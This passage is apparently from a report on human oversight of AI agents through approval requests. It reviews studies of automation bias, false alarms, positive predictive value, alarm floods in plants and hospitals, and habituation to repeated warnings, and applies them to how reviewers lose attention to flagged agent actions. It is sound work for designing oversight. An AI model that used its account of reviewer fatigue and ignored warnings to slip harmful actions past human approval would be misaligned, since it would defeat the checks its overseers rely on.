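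Skitka's training had the reverse effect, reducing commission errors but not omissions. Her students only heard about the errors. A warning like that may make someone check a gauge when a directive appears, but not keep them checking when nothing happens. With 24 participants, Bahner and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect on commission errors.

In a related experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*) varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than good experiences did. This is encouraging for reviewers who have caught an agent in a serious mistake, but less so for those facing its first mistake after a long run of good behaviour.

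The review by Parasuraman and Manzey states flatly that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If "prevent" means "eliminate", the studies here agree.

### Alarms that people can check

Skitka's scenarios showed people the evidence, and the plant simulations let them look it up but gave them an aid that was nearly always right. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) examined, in four experiments with 256 participants in total, how people respond when they can check a machine whose advice ranges from mostly wrong to mostly right.

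The participants played operators in a chemical plant. For each container of product, a detector showed a green light for good quality or a red alarm for a fault, and the participant could send the container back for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they had to keep ordering chemicals, which required mental arithmetic. They earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, whether they passed a faulty container or sent back a good one.

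The detector caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. If 5 containers in 100 are faulty, it gives 4 true alarms and 38 false ones, so about one alarm in ten is true. The researchers changed only the number of faulty containers to create groups in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. They let participants learn this in a practice round and then told them the exact figures.

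In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. In the others, they could open "alarm validity information" by clicking a "check" button and choosing the container from a list. After two seconds, they saw an image that always showed the container's correct temperature. Checking took about eight seconds in total, during which they couldn't order chemicals.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check an alarm? | Other tasks | Who ignored almost all alarms? |
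|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | 1 | 16 of the 35 people for whom at most half the alarms were true |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | 1 | None of the 32 people for whom 10% or 30% were true |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | 1 | 3 of the 36 people for whom at most half were true |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | 2 | 3 of the 12 people for whom 10% were true |

(For experiment 3, "almost all" means more than 80% of alarms, and for the others more than 90%.)

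Without a way to check, ignoring the alarms was sensible. If nine alarms in ten are false and nothing distinguishes the true one, a person who ignores them all is right 90% of the time, and no other strategy does better when both kinds of error are penalized equally. When people could check, they rarely ignored alarms. Even those who knew that 90% of their alarms were false checked most of them, and they made the right decision after 98% of alarms. This suggests that apparent indifference to warnings is partly a reaction to having no way to judge them, so showing independent facts beside a recommendation may help.

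The 98% figure also suggests that people rarely opened the temperature image and then dismissed it, since doing so routinely would have lowered the figure. But this evidence was unusually easy to accept, because the image settled the question completely and participants knew it was always right. The researchers say they don't know how well less conclusive information would work.

Manzey and colleagues describe the checking of mostly false alarms as excessive because it took time from the other task, but this seems right only for the least reliable alarms. Where at most half of the alarms were true, participants in the second experiment placed about 61 orders per round, compared with 75 in the first. At 1.5 points an order, the difference was worth about 21 points. Ignoring a true alarm left a participant four points worse off than responding correctly, because they lost two points instead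 of gaining two. Where 10% of alarms were true, checking all of them could therefore gain only about 16 points over ignoring them all, so the participants probably lost slightly by being so careful. Where 30% were true, checking could gain about 58 points, so it was well worth it. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments.

Participants were less careful with alarms that were usually right. When 90% of alarms were true, participants mostly followed them without checking and made the correct decision 87% of the time. Following every alarm would have been correct 90% of the time. They may have left some alarms unanswered while checking another container, since each container stayed at the station for only five seconds.

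In the two extreme groups, ignoring every alarm when 10% were true and following every alarm when 90% were true carried the same one-in-ten risk of error. Yet participants accepted that risk when it came from following the machine's recommendation and paid to avoid it when it came from doing nothing. The researchers suggest that people may have felt that missing a fault was worse than needless rework, despite the equal penalties, or that they may tolerate an error more readily when they have followed a machine's advice. They connect this with action bias, and Skitka's reactor scenario is open to the same two readings.

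The group with 90% true alarms is the closest match for approval requests. An agent that people keep using is presumably right most of the time, and its request recommends an action. If the line about the invoice rows appears only after the reviewer clicks on "details", these results suggest that many reviewers will approve without opening it. People are most likely to fetch evidence when they already doubt the machine, but automation bias leads to errors when they trust it. Displaying the line on the request itself removes the eight seconds, though Manzey and colleagues didn't test this.

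The third experiment slowed the check to about 14 seconds by requiring participants to inspect temperature and pressure. They checked somewhat less often overall, but the pattern stayed the same. The fourth experiment changed their behavior more by adding another task, in which they had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Participants with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them, and those whose alarms were true 70% of the time followed most of them without checking. Checking remained the most common response only in the groups with 30% and 50% true alarms. How many other things a person has to do at the time seems to matter more than how long a check takes, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional account.

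Conditions in the experiments favored checking more than those in most workplaces do. Acting on a false alarm took one click, there was only one kind of alarm, and both types of error carried the same known penalty. Real operators handle several connected alarms, and in a plant a missed fault can be far worse than wasted effort. The researchers note that low effort may have made people readier to follow alarms directly, and that equal penalties may have made them readier to ignore alarms they couldn't check. As another way of informing people besides letting them open the evidence, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) mention the likelihood alarm, which indicates how probable it is that something is really wrong.

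Participants could also check the green lights, and they quickly lost confidence in them. In the second experiment, they checked none of the green lights when one in 50 was wrong, but about 40% when one in 14 was wrong. With the additional task in the fourth experiment, the same loss of accuracy led them to check only about 9%. A busy reviewer who sees no line about where a file came from is similarly unlikely to ask whether the recorder missed something.

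## How false warnings change the response to true ones

In the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the same detector gave mostly false alarms to some groups and mostly true ones to others. The difference came from the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. The base rate is probably low for approval requests, since few people would keep using an agent that regularly asked to do something harmful.

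### How many warnings are right

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and a reviewer should refuse 10 of them. A recorder adds a warning to 9 of those 10 and to 5% of the 990 good requests, which is about 50. Of the roughly 59 warnings the reviewer sees, 9 are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 15%.

The general formula uses the base rate b, the recorder's hit rate h (the share of bad requests that get a warning) and its false-alarm rate f (the share of good requests that get one):

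PPV = bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

(The H and F of the earlier formulas described reviewers' refusals. Here h and f describe the recorder.)

| Recorder and requests | Right warnings | False warnings | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catches 9 of 10 bad requests, flags 5% of good ones | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Catches all 10, flags 5% of good ones | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Catches 9 of 10, flags 0.5% of good ones | 9 | 5 | 64% |
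| The first recorder, when 100 requests in 1,000 are bad | 90 | 45 | 67% |

Catching the last bad request hardly changes the PPV (the share of warnings that are correct). Cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it from 15% to 64%, but that takes a much better detector. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, if the designers only made the first recorder strict enough to flag 0.5% of good requests, it would catch about 6 of the 10 bad ones instead of 9. Danger warnings often have a low PPV even with very strict thresholds, according to *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995).

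### When a warning should change the decision

A PPV of 15% doesn't mean that the reviewer should ignore the warning. Whether to refuse also depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and the calculation is easiest in odds. Before any warning, the odds that a request is bad are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the warning appears on bad requests than on good ones, here 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds once the reviewer has seen the warning:

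1/99 × 18 = 0.18

This is the same 15% in another form, about 2 bad requests for every 11 good ones.

Let p be the chance that the flagged request is bad. Approving it costs, on average, p times the cost of a wrong approval. Refusing it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong refusal. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a wrong approval.

The left side is the posterior odds. At 0.18, refusing is the better choice only if a wrong approval does at least 5.5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Sending a company's raw invoices to an outsider may easily be that much worse than delaying a report by an hour, but renaming the wrong folder may not be. With the recorder that flags only 0.5% of good requests, the likelihood ratio is 180 and the posterior odds are 1.8, so refusing is better even when a wrong approval does only 0.55 times as much harm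 as a wrong refusal.

Suppose a wrong refusal counts as one unit of loss and a wrong approval as three. Over 1,000 requests, a reviewer who ignores the first recorder's warnings approves 10 bad requests and loses 30 units. A reviewer who refuses every flagged request loses about 53 units, nearly all from refusing good requests. If a wrong approval counts as 20 units instead, the reviewer who ignores the warnings loses 200 units and the one who refuses every flagged request loses about 70.

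The absence of a warning is also evidence. The first recorder shows no warning on 10% of bad requests and 95% of good ones, so the absence of a warning has a likelihood ratio of about 0.105 and lowers the odds that a request is bad from 1:99 to about 1:940. The recorder is useful only if the reviewer considers a wrong approval between 5.5 and 940 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is a wide range. Below that range the reviewer should approve every request, flagged or not, and above it the reviewer should refuse them all.

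The reviewer can often check the request before deciding. A check that settles the question completely is worth making if it costs less than the average loss from deciding without it. At a cost ratio of 3, the reviewer would otherwise approve the flagged request and lose 0.46 units on average (about 15% of 3). At a ratio of 20, the reviewer would otherwise refuse and lose 0.85 units on average, so a more costly check can be worth making. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation by Schuler (2024), also works out a best strategy for people who can check, though he says it still needs testing.

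### True statements that carry no information

The likelihood ratio also explains why an accurate annotation can be no help. "This file will leave the company" is true of everything the agent sends to the external auditor. Because the line appears beside every request, good or bad, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds that a request is bad stay at 1 to 99.

The line about raw invoice rows can have nearly the same fault, because it can also appear beside acceptable files of totals. Suppose it appears beside 9 of the 10 bad requests and half of the 990 good ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8. The reviewer would see the line on 504 requests, and 495 of them would be good, so fewer than 2% would be bad. A wrong approval would have to do 55 times as much harm as a wrong refusal before the line alone justified refusing.

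All 500 statements would be true. An independent fact should therefore be judged by the share of requests carrying it that deserve refusal, and that share can be very low even if the recorder is always accurate. A reviewer who takes the line as a warning will learn to ignore it, much as if it were false.

A more specific fact is stronger evidence. The line "Contains 412 individual invoice rows" might appear beside the same 9 bad requests and only 5 good ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 180. A second fact can also help, because the likelihood ratios of independent facts multiply. Two facts with a ratio of 18 each would raise the odds that a request is bad to 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%. But two lines from one log are rarely independent, since both will be wrong if the recorder has confused two files.

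### Slower responses and fewer responses

People in laboratories do respond less to warnings that are often false, and some do so in a way that fits the calculation. Getty and colleagues had participants do a tracking task while warnings occasionally appeared. Bonuses and penalties rewarded accurate tracking and quick responses to the warnings, so attending to one task could reduce the reward from the other. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most responses were quick when at least 39% of the warnings were true, and most were slow at 25%, the lowest value in the experiment.

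For middle-to-low values, response times fell into a quick cluster and a slow one, so an average would have suggested a moderate delay that was uncommon. Getty and colleagues judged the participants' strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs. The shift somewhere between 39% and 25% therefore depends on those payoffs and is not a general limit below which people stop heeding warnings. It would have moved if the experimenters had paid more for speed. The first recorder's 15% is lower than any value Getty and colleagues tested, and they describe the experiment as preliminary.

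Response rates followed a less sensible pattern in a larger study, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995). In it, 138 undergraduates did a demanding manual task with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The alarms also varied in urgency, from a green light with a mild cockpit sound to a red light with an urgent one. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly three in four when three in four were true. About 10% answered all alarms or none.

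Such probability matching can lead to more errors than answering every alarm. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because most of the alarms they skip are true. A reviewer who refused a random 15% of the first recorder's flagged requests would stop one or two of the nine bad ones. However bad each kind of error is, refusing all the flagged requests or approving all of them, whichever gives the better result, would do at least as well, because refusing some at random gives a weighted average of those two results.

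Responding to some alarms and ignoring others makes sense if people can tell which alarms are more likely to be true, or think they have spotted a pattern. In *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, people making choices for money still matched their choices to the probabilities when nobody could identify or exploit a pattern. Many of those who matched rated always choosing the likelier option as the better strategy once it was described to them. Those who matched also scored lower than the others on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. Matching therefore seems to be a first impulse that people can correct but often don't. Telling reviewers which policy suits the consequences of each kind of error could help them more than telling them to be careful.

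The 90% figure doesn't hold everywhere. Manzey and colleagues expected probability matching in their first experiment, in which participants couldn't check alarms, and the group averages seemed to confirm it at first. But 35 of the 56 participants answered nearly all alarms or nearly none. When at most half of the alarms were true, as many participants answered some alarms as ignored nearly all of them. Even those who answered only some mostly answered more than matching would predict, such as 66% when half were true. Knowing the exact figures may have made an all-or-nothing policy easier to see. Similarly, if a team of reviewers refuses half of its flagged requests, each reviewer may be refusing half, or some may always refuse while others never do.

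### Does a false warning weaken trust in silence?

Meyer's distinction between compliance (acting on a warning) and reliance (assuming all is well without one) suggests that false warnings give people a reason to comply less, while missed problems give them a reason to rely less. When the recorder's false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, the odds that a flagged request is bad fall to a tenth of their previous value. The odds that an unflagged request is bad barely change, from 1 in 985 to 1 in 940. A reviewer with good judgement should therefore trust warnings less, but has almost no reason to begin scrutinizing requests without them.

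Dixon and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students kept a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when its value left a safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a voice that announced every failure and gave no false alarms. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid announced all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The experimenters told the students in these two groups which kind of error to expect.

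| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond when the aid correctly announced a failure | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students who had heard many of them took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid. They were slower even than students with no aid, presumably because they stopped to check the gauge, yet they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose aid never gave a false alarm responded to its alarms as fast as if it had been perfect.

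In Dixon's study, the students whose aid missed failures overlooked only 5% of the unannounced ones, whereas Skitka's students overlooked 41% of the events their aid didn't announce. Dixon's aid failed to announce 32 of 40 failures, and the students had been warned that it would miss failures. Skitka's aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. People seem to watch for themselves when an aid is plainly unhelpful, and to miss things when it is nearly always right.

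It is less clear whether false alarms also reduced reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average error was 243 with false alarms and 182 with misses, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups. (The report gives 98 for the students without an aid but also says that the perfect aid improved tracking, so it probably swapped the last two figures.) The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could fully trust its silence, but they evidently kept looking at the gauge. The researchers concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent.

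The students with that aid may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm, rather than because they distrusted the aid's silence. An alarm came in 72 of the 80 trials, and only 40 of the 72 were true, so in the opening seconds a student could expect to have to check an alarm against a difficult gauge soon. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that these students then responded more slowly, when preparation should have made them faster. The students' final answers, however, suggest little distrust. When the aid was rightly silent, the students with false alarms agreed with it 92% of the time, and those with the perfect aid 93%.

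The researchers also suggest that frequent alarms may have interrupted the tracking, or that such noticeable errors may have lowered the students' trust in the aid as a whole. Keller and Rice make a similar distinction in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, where people using several aids at once may trust each one separately or trust them all to the same degree. If reviewers judge a screen with multiple annotations as a whole, a useless line about file origins will also weaken their response to an accurate line about the recipient.

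Results from other experiments differ on which error does more harm. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task while an alert warned of aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses across 80 aircraft. In a second, with 12 new pilots, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The second group was more sensitive to conflicts (3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first) and tracked better, though its responses were about a second slower in some conditions. Wickens and Colcombe can't fully explain so large a gain, and some of it may come from differences between the two groups of pilots.

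The two results are compatible if the proportion of alerts that are false matters. About 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were true, compared with 56% in the study by Dixon and colleagues, where the aid also had no misses that more false alarms could have prevented. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems in which fewer than half of the alerts are true, which would include the first recorder.

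The evidence leans towards Meyer's view that people's responses to warnings and to silence are independent. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, three groups had green lights that were right at least 86% of the time, but their alarms were true 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Everyone in all three groups relied on the green lights, however many false alarms they had seen. Schuler pooled earlier studies and found that people more often followed alarms without checking as the alarms' predictive value rose, and more often trusted silence as its predictive value rose. The 125 participants in his own experiment also adapted to alarms and silence separately. False warnings reliably weaken the response to warnings, and any further effect on the response to silence is probably smaller and depends on the task.

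### The reliability below which an aid stops helping

Dixon's students who received false alarms would have detected failures better with no aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared studies in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid and could always see the raw data. They estimated that an aid is worse than none when it is correct less than about 70% of the time. This is a little surprising, since people who can see the raw data could ignore the aid. Wickens and Colcombe explain that people may keep depending on an aid even after it makes their performance worse.

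The figure is often used, but it is imprecise. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using 12 studies. They estimated 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its PPV, so they could not propose a minimum PPV.

Percentage correct is also the wrong measure when bad cases are rare. The first recorder is right on about 949 of 1,000 requests, mostly because it correctly gives no warning on 940 good ones. It easily passes a 70% test even though 85% of its warnings are false. A recorder that never gave a warning would score 99%. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with an aid that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The aid scored above their threshold when they counted every case where it correctly gave no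 warning, and below even the lower end of the interval when they counted none of them. A vendor who advertises an approval screen as "95% accurate" could be describing either a useful recorder or one that never gives a warning.

### Justified and harmful drops in response

A reviewer who ignores the first recorder's warnings is acting reasonably if a wrong approval is three times as bad as a wrong refusal and checking would take all afternoon, but is making a serious mistake if a wrong approval is 20 times as bad. Someone who watches only the response rate can't tell these cases apart. Manzey and colleagues point out that the policy with the most correct decisions may not be the safest one.

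A wrong decision can also affect the reviewer and the organisation differently. The reviewer hears a complaint about every report that arrives late, while the company and its customers bear most of the damage from a leak. Ignoring warnings may then be rational for the reviewer but harmful to everyone else, and training in probability wouldn't fix that problem.

Some drops in response are harmful because they outlast the reason for them. If attackers begin targeting the agent and bad requests become ten times as common, the first recorder's warnings go from 15% right to 67% right, even though the recorder hasn't changed. A reviewer who learned to ignore the warnings in quiet months should now start refusing the flagged requests, but may not notice that the warnings have become more reliable. Participants in these laboratory studies could adjust because they got feedback. Dixon's screen flashed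 green or red after every trial, and Schuler's participants also learned from each trial. Someone who approves a file transfer may never find out that it was a mistake. Chance can also mislead new reviewers. With a PPV of 15%, about one in five would see at least ten false warnings before the first true one.

People also give accurate aids too little weight. Participants in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* had an aid with a sensitivity of 3, which makes it right about 93% of the time when the two kinds of case are equally common. The aid also showed its level of confidence. With its help, participants performed only slightly better than the least efficient models of combining two opinions predicted, and they combined its judgements with their own less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. A weak response to a warning therefore does not prove that earlier false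 alarms caused it, and making the recorder more accurate may not be enough to get reviewers to use its warnings.

Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to obey alarms they can't check when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots, for instance, normally have to follow every instruction from the system that prevents mid-air collisions. For alarms that are true more than half the time, the researchers go further and suggest automating the response, since people would follow nearly all of them anyway. The better recorder's warnings are true 64% of the time, so this would mean blocking flagged requests without asking anyone. That makes sense only if the reviewer has no information that the recorder lacks. A reviewer who remembers that the user asked for summary totals, or who can open report.csv, can separate the nine bad requests from the five good ones, which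 a rule based only on warnings can't do.

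## How the number and repetition of warnings wear down attention

False warnings are only one cause of alarm fatigue. People may also face more warnings than they can handle in the time available, or get used to a warning that keeps repeating. These causes call for different remedies.

Suppose a recorder flags 59 requests in a day, and each takes five minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take almost five hours, even if every warning were right. A more accurate recorder would reduce that time only by giving fewer warnings. But if the reviewer has habituated to the line about file origins, extra time might not help, though changing how the line looks might.

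### More alarms than operators can handle

The clearest cases of overload come from control rooms. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. In the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms. If they had divided the alarms evenly, each operator would have had about five seconds to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond.

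Many of the alarms in such a flood may be true. When one vessel overfills, levels, pressures and flows elsewhere also leave their normal ranges, and each can set off its own alarm. Operators have to find the alarm that points to the cause, and better detectors would not solve that problem.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the excessive number of alarms among several failings. The control system also showed a shut valve as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The accident therefore can't show what the operators would have done with 20 alarms instead of 275. Even with more time to study the screens, they would have seen the wrong position for the valve.

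In *Alarming performance* (1998), Bransby and Jenkinson reported their survey for the HSE of how chemical and power plants managed their alarms. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the HSE's research report of the same year concluded that the problems at the refinery were widespread in industry and preventable. In 1997, the HSE had recommended that plants give operators no more alarms than they can effectively monitor and make the safety-critical ones easy to tell apart. It also advised against letting a plant's ultimate safety depend on someone answering an alarm.

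In a benchmark associated with the industry guide EEMUA 191 and the standard ISA-18.2, an acceptable average for one plant operator in steady running is about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than ten in ten minutes is a flood. The benchmark is based more on plant surveys and engineers' judgement than on experiments that raised the alarm rate until operators began to fail. It also doesn't transfer directly to approval requests, because responding to a plant alarm can take many minutes, while a reviewer may need only ten seconds to read where a file came from.

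### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital monitors produce large numbers of alarms even on ordinary days. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. There were 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes from those two alone, roughly two and a half times the rate set by the process-industry benchmark.

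Four nurse scientists judged whether 12,671 heart rhythm alarms were true, using seven electrical traces of the heart and, where needed, blood pressure and oxygen readings.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---:|---:|
| No heartbeat (asystole) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause in the heartbeat | 2,239 | 88% |
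| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 97% |
| All six types | 12,671 | 89% |

A single patient set off 45% of these alarms. The patient's heart signal was weak on most of the traces, and the software didn't use the one trace where the signal was strong enough. But even if all 5,725 of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many true alarms required no action. One patient had an implanted device that automatically ended each episode of ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast rhythm). Among the other patients, 168 alarms for this rhythm were true, but only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds after which guidelines recommend treatment, all of them life-threatening. A nurse would hear roughly 300 alarms for this rhythm, true or false, for each one that signalled such an emergency.

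Another patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat and a heart rate averaging 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. This patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, though the staff must have known about both conditions by the end of the first hour. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the rhythm alarm to a silent message.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but not nurses' responses, so their figures don't show how the alarm burden affected nurses. They also describe a patient whose heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue, though the staff may have noticed the alarms and later forgotten them.

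*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on portable monitors, covers 48 studies of alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and four a mixture. In some studies, staff ignored or deliberately disabled alarms. These counts don't show how large the effects were.

Asking staff whether they feel fatigued can't replace measuring how they respond to alerts, because someone who dismisses every alert without reading it may not feel tired. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant reported no fatigue because the alerts were too ineffective for anyone to rely on.

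### Overridden alerts in clinics

When a doctor prescribes a drug that interacts badly with another, the electronic patient record shows an alert. The doctor can usually override it, and the system logs the response. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. In the paper's own data from primary care, clinicians accepted fewer than 1%.

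A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate. For example, a patient may have taken two interacting drugs together for years without harm. Ancker and colleagues say many overrides are appropriate because clinicians know things the record doesn't contain, but they couldn't judge each of more than a million alerts.

Ancker and colleagues used the logs to compare two explanations of alert fatigue. If clinicians have too much to sort through, those with more work, more complicated patients and more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. If repetition desensitizes them, they should accept a new alert less often over time. The data covered 112 clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. Because the clinicians accepted so few drug alerts, the clearest results concern about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

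Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. A reminder counted as repeated if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference.

If extra reminders really cause clinicians to accept a smaller share of them, adding reminders soon reduces the total number accepted. A clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 60 reminders per 100 visits. If a fourth reminder per visit were added, acceptance would fall to 14%, and the total would drop to 56. The median in the study was 3.2 reminders per visit, so many clinicians may already be past the point where adding one helps.

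Accepting few reminders may also cause clinicians to see more of them, and more repeats, because a dismissed reminder will probably come back at a later visit. After dismissing a reminder, clinicians dismissed 88% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 52% after accepting it. The reason for the first dismissal may still have applied, for example if the patient continued to refuse a vaccine, so this difference needn't mean that repetition had worn clinicians down.

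Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect that these clinicians differed in some unmeasured way, such as having patients who take many medicines, but similar differences could explain the results that support overload. The number of visits in a year is also a poor measure of how rushed a clinician is, because a part-time doctor with few visits can be busy all day. The lack of a workload effect is therefore weak evidence against Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that people monitor automation less well when they have other tasks.

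Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. Of six new reminders with enough data, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. But the organisation had used the same record system since 2003, and its clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so many may have grown used to the format before any of the six appeared. Monthly averages would also miss a decline that ended within the first few viewings. In an earlier study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

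### Seeing the same security warning again

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) measured responses to repeated computer security warnings using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015). The study also tested a "polymorphic" warning, which keeps changing its appearance, and found that people habituated to it less.

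In *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) scanned another 25 people, then used mouse movements to estimate the attention of 80 others who worked on their own computers. The varied warnings held attention better in both groups.

These studies didn't follow people for long enough to show whether attention recovers after a break. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and 20 others in four different forms, with a red background, an added symbol, a jiggle or a zoom. Each image appeared for three seconds, and participants rated how severe each warning was. The study also included pictures of ordinary software, some repeated and some new, to separate habituation from general tiredness.

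On the first day, participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in an image. By the fifth day this had fallen to 7.35, a drop of about a fifth. The researchers' estimates imply that the average fell by about 0.76 over a day's four viewings and recovered by 0.37, roughly half, by the next session. Brain activity also partly recovered overnight, but the recovery before the last day was no longer statistically significant. Vance and colleagues report that the overnight recovery in eye movements also shrank during the week, but the statistic they give doesn't reach the usual threshold for significance.

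Changing the warning's appearance slowed the loss of fixations by about a third within a day and by about a fifth across the week, but it did not increase the overnight recovery. These effects are modest and concern how much people looked at the warning, not what they decided. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that someone may recognise a warning at a glance, pay it little attention and still obey it.

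The researchers therefore ran a field experiment to measure decisions. Every weekday for three weeks, students visited an app store on their own Android phones and installed and ranked three apps. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The instructions prohibited installing any app that requested permission to charge the student's credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Students first had to pass a quiz on these rules. The researchers pretended to have no connection with the store, and warned students that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

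The 102 students who stayed in the study for at least seven days saw about five warnings per weekday. The permission screen always looked the same for 55 of them. For the other 47, it looked different each time, with a new set of designs every four days. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% with the fixed design and 76% with the varied one.

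Each additional warning lowered the odds of a correct refusal by about 3% with the fixed design and by about 1% with the varied one. Over the roughly 70 warnings that a student saw, this added up to a large difference. After a break of a day or more, the odds of a correct refusal were about twice as high, but this result is uncertain because it passes the usual significance threshold only with a one-sided test.

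The fixed screen looked the same for every app while the permissions listed on it changed, and many students approved apps they had known to refuse in the first week. Reviewers may likewise stop paying attention to a line that reads "built from raw invoice rows" on one request and "built from the public price list" on the next if it always appears in the same grey box.

The students' refusals may have declined for reasons other than repetition. Nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app, so they may have learned that ignoring the warnings was harmless, a cry-wolf effect. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to the students who saw the varied design either, yet their refusals fell much less. This is a good argument that appearance mattered, but it accounts for only 21 of the 32 percentage points that the fixed group lost. The varied group's 11-point fall could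 be due to habituation to the changing designs, the cry-wolf effect or boredom with rating apps. Half the varied designs were also animated, which may have made students pause long enough to read.

The researchers analysed only the risky apps, so the varied design may simply have made students more willing to refuse any app. Refusing would have been easy, since they needed only three of the ten apps in each day's category.

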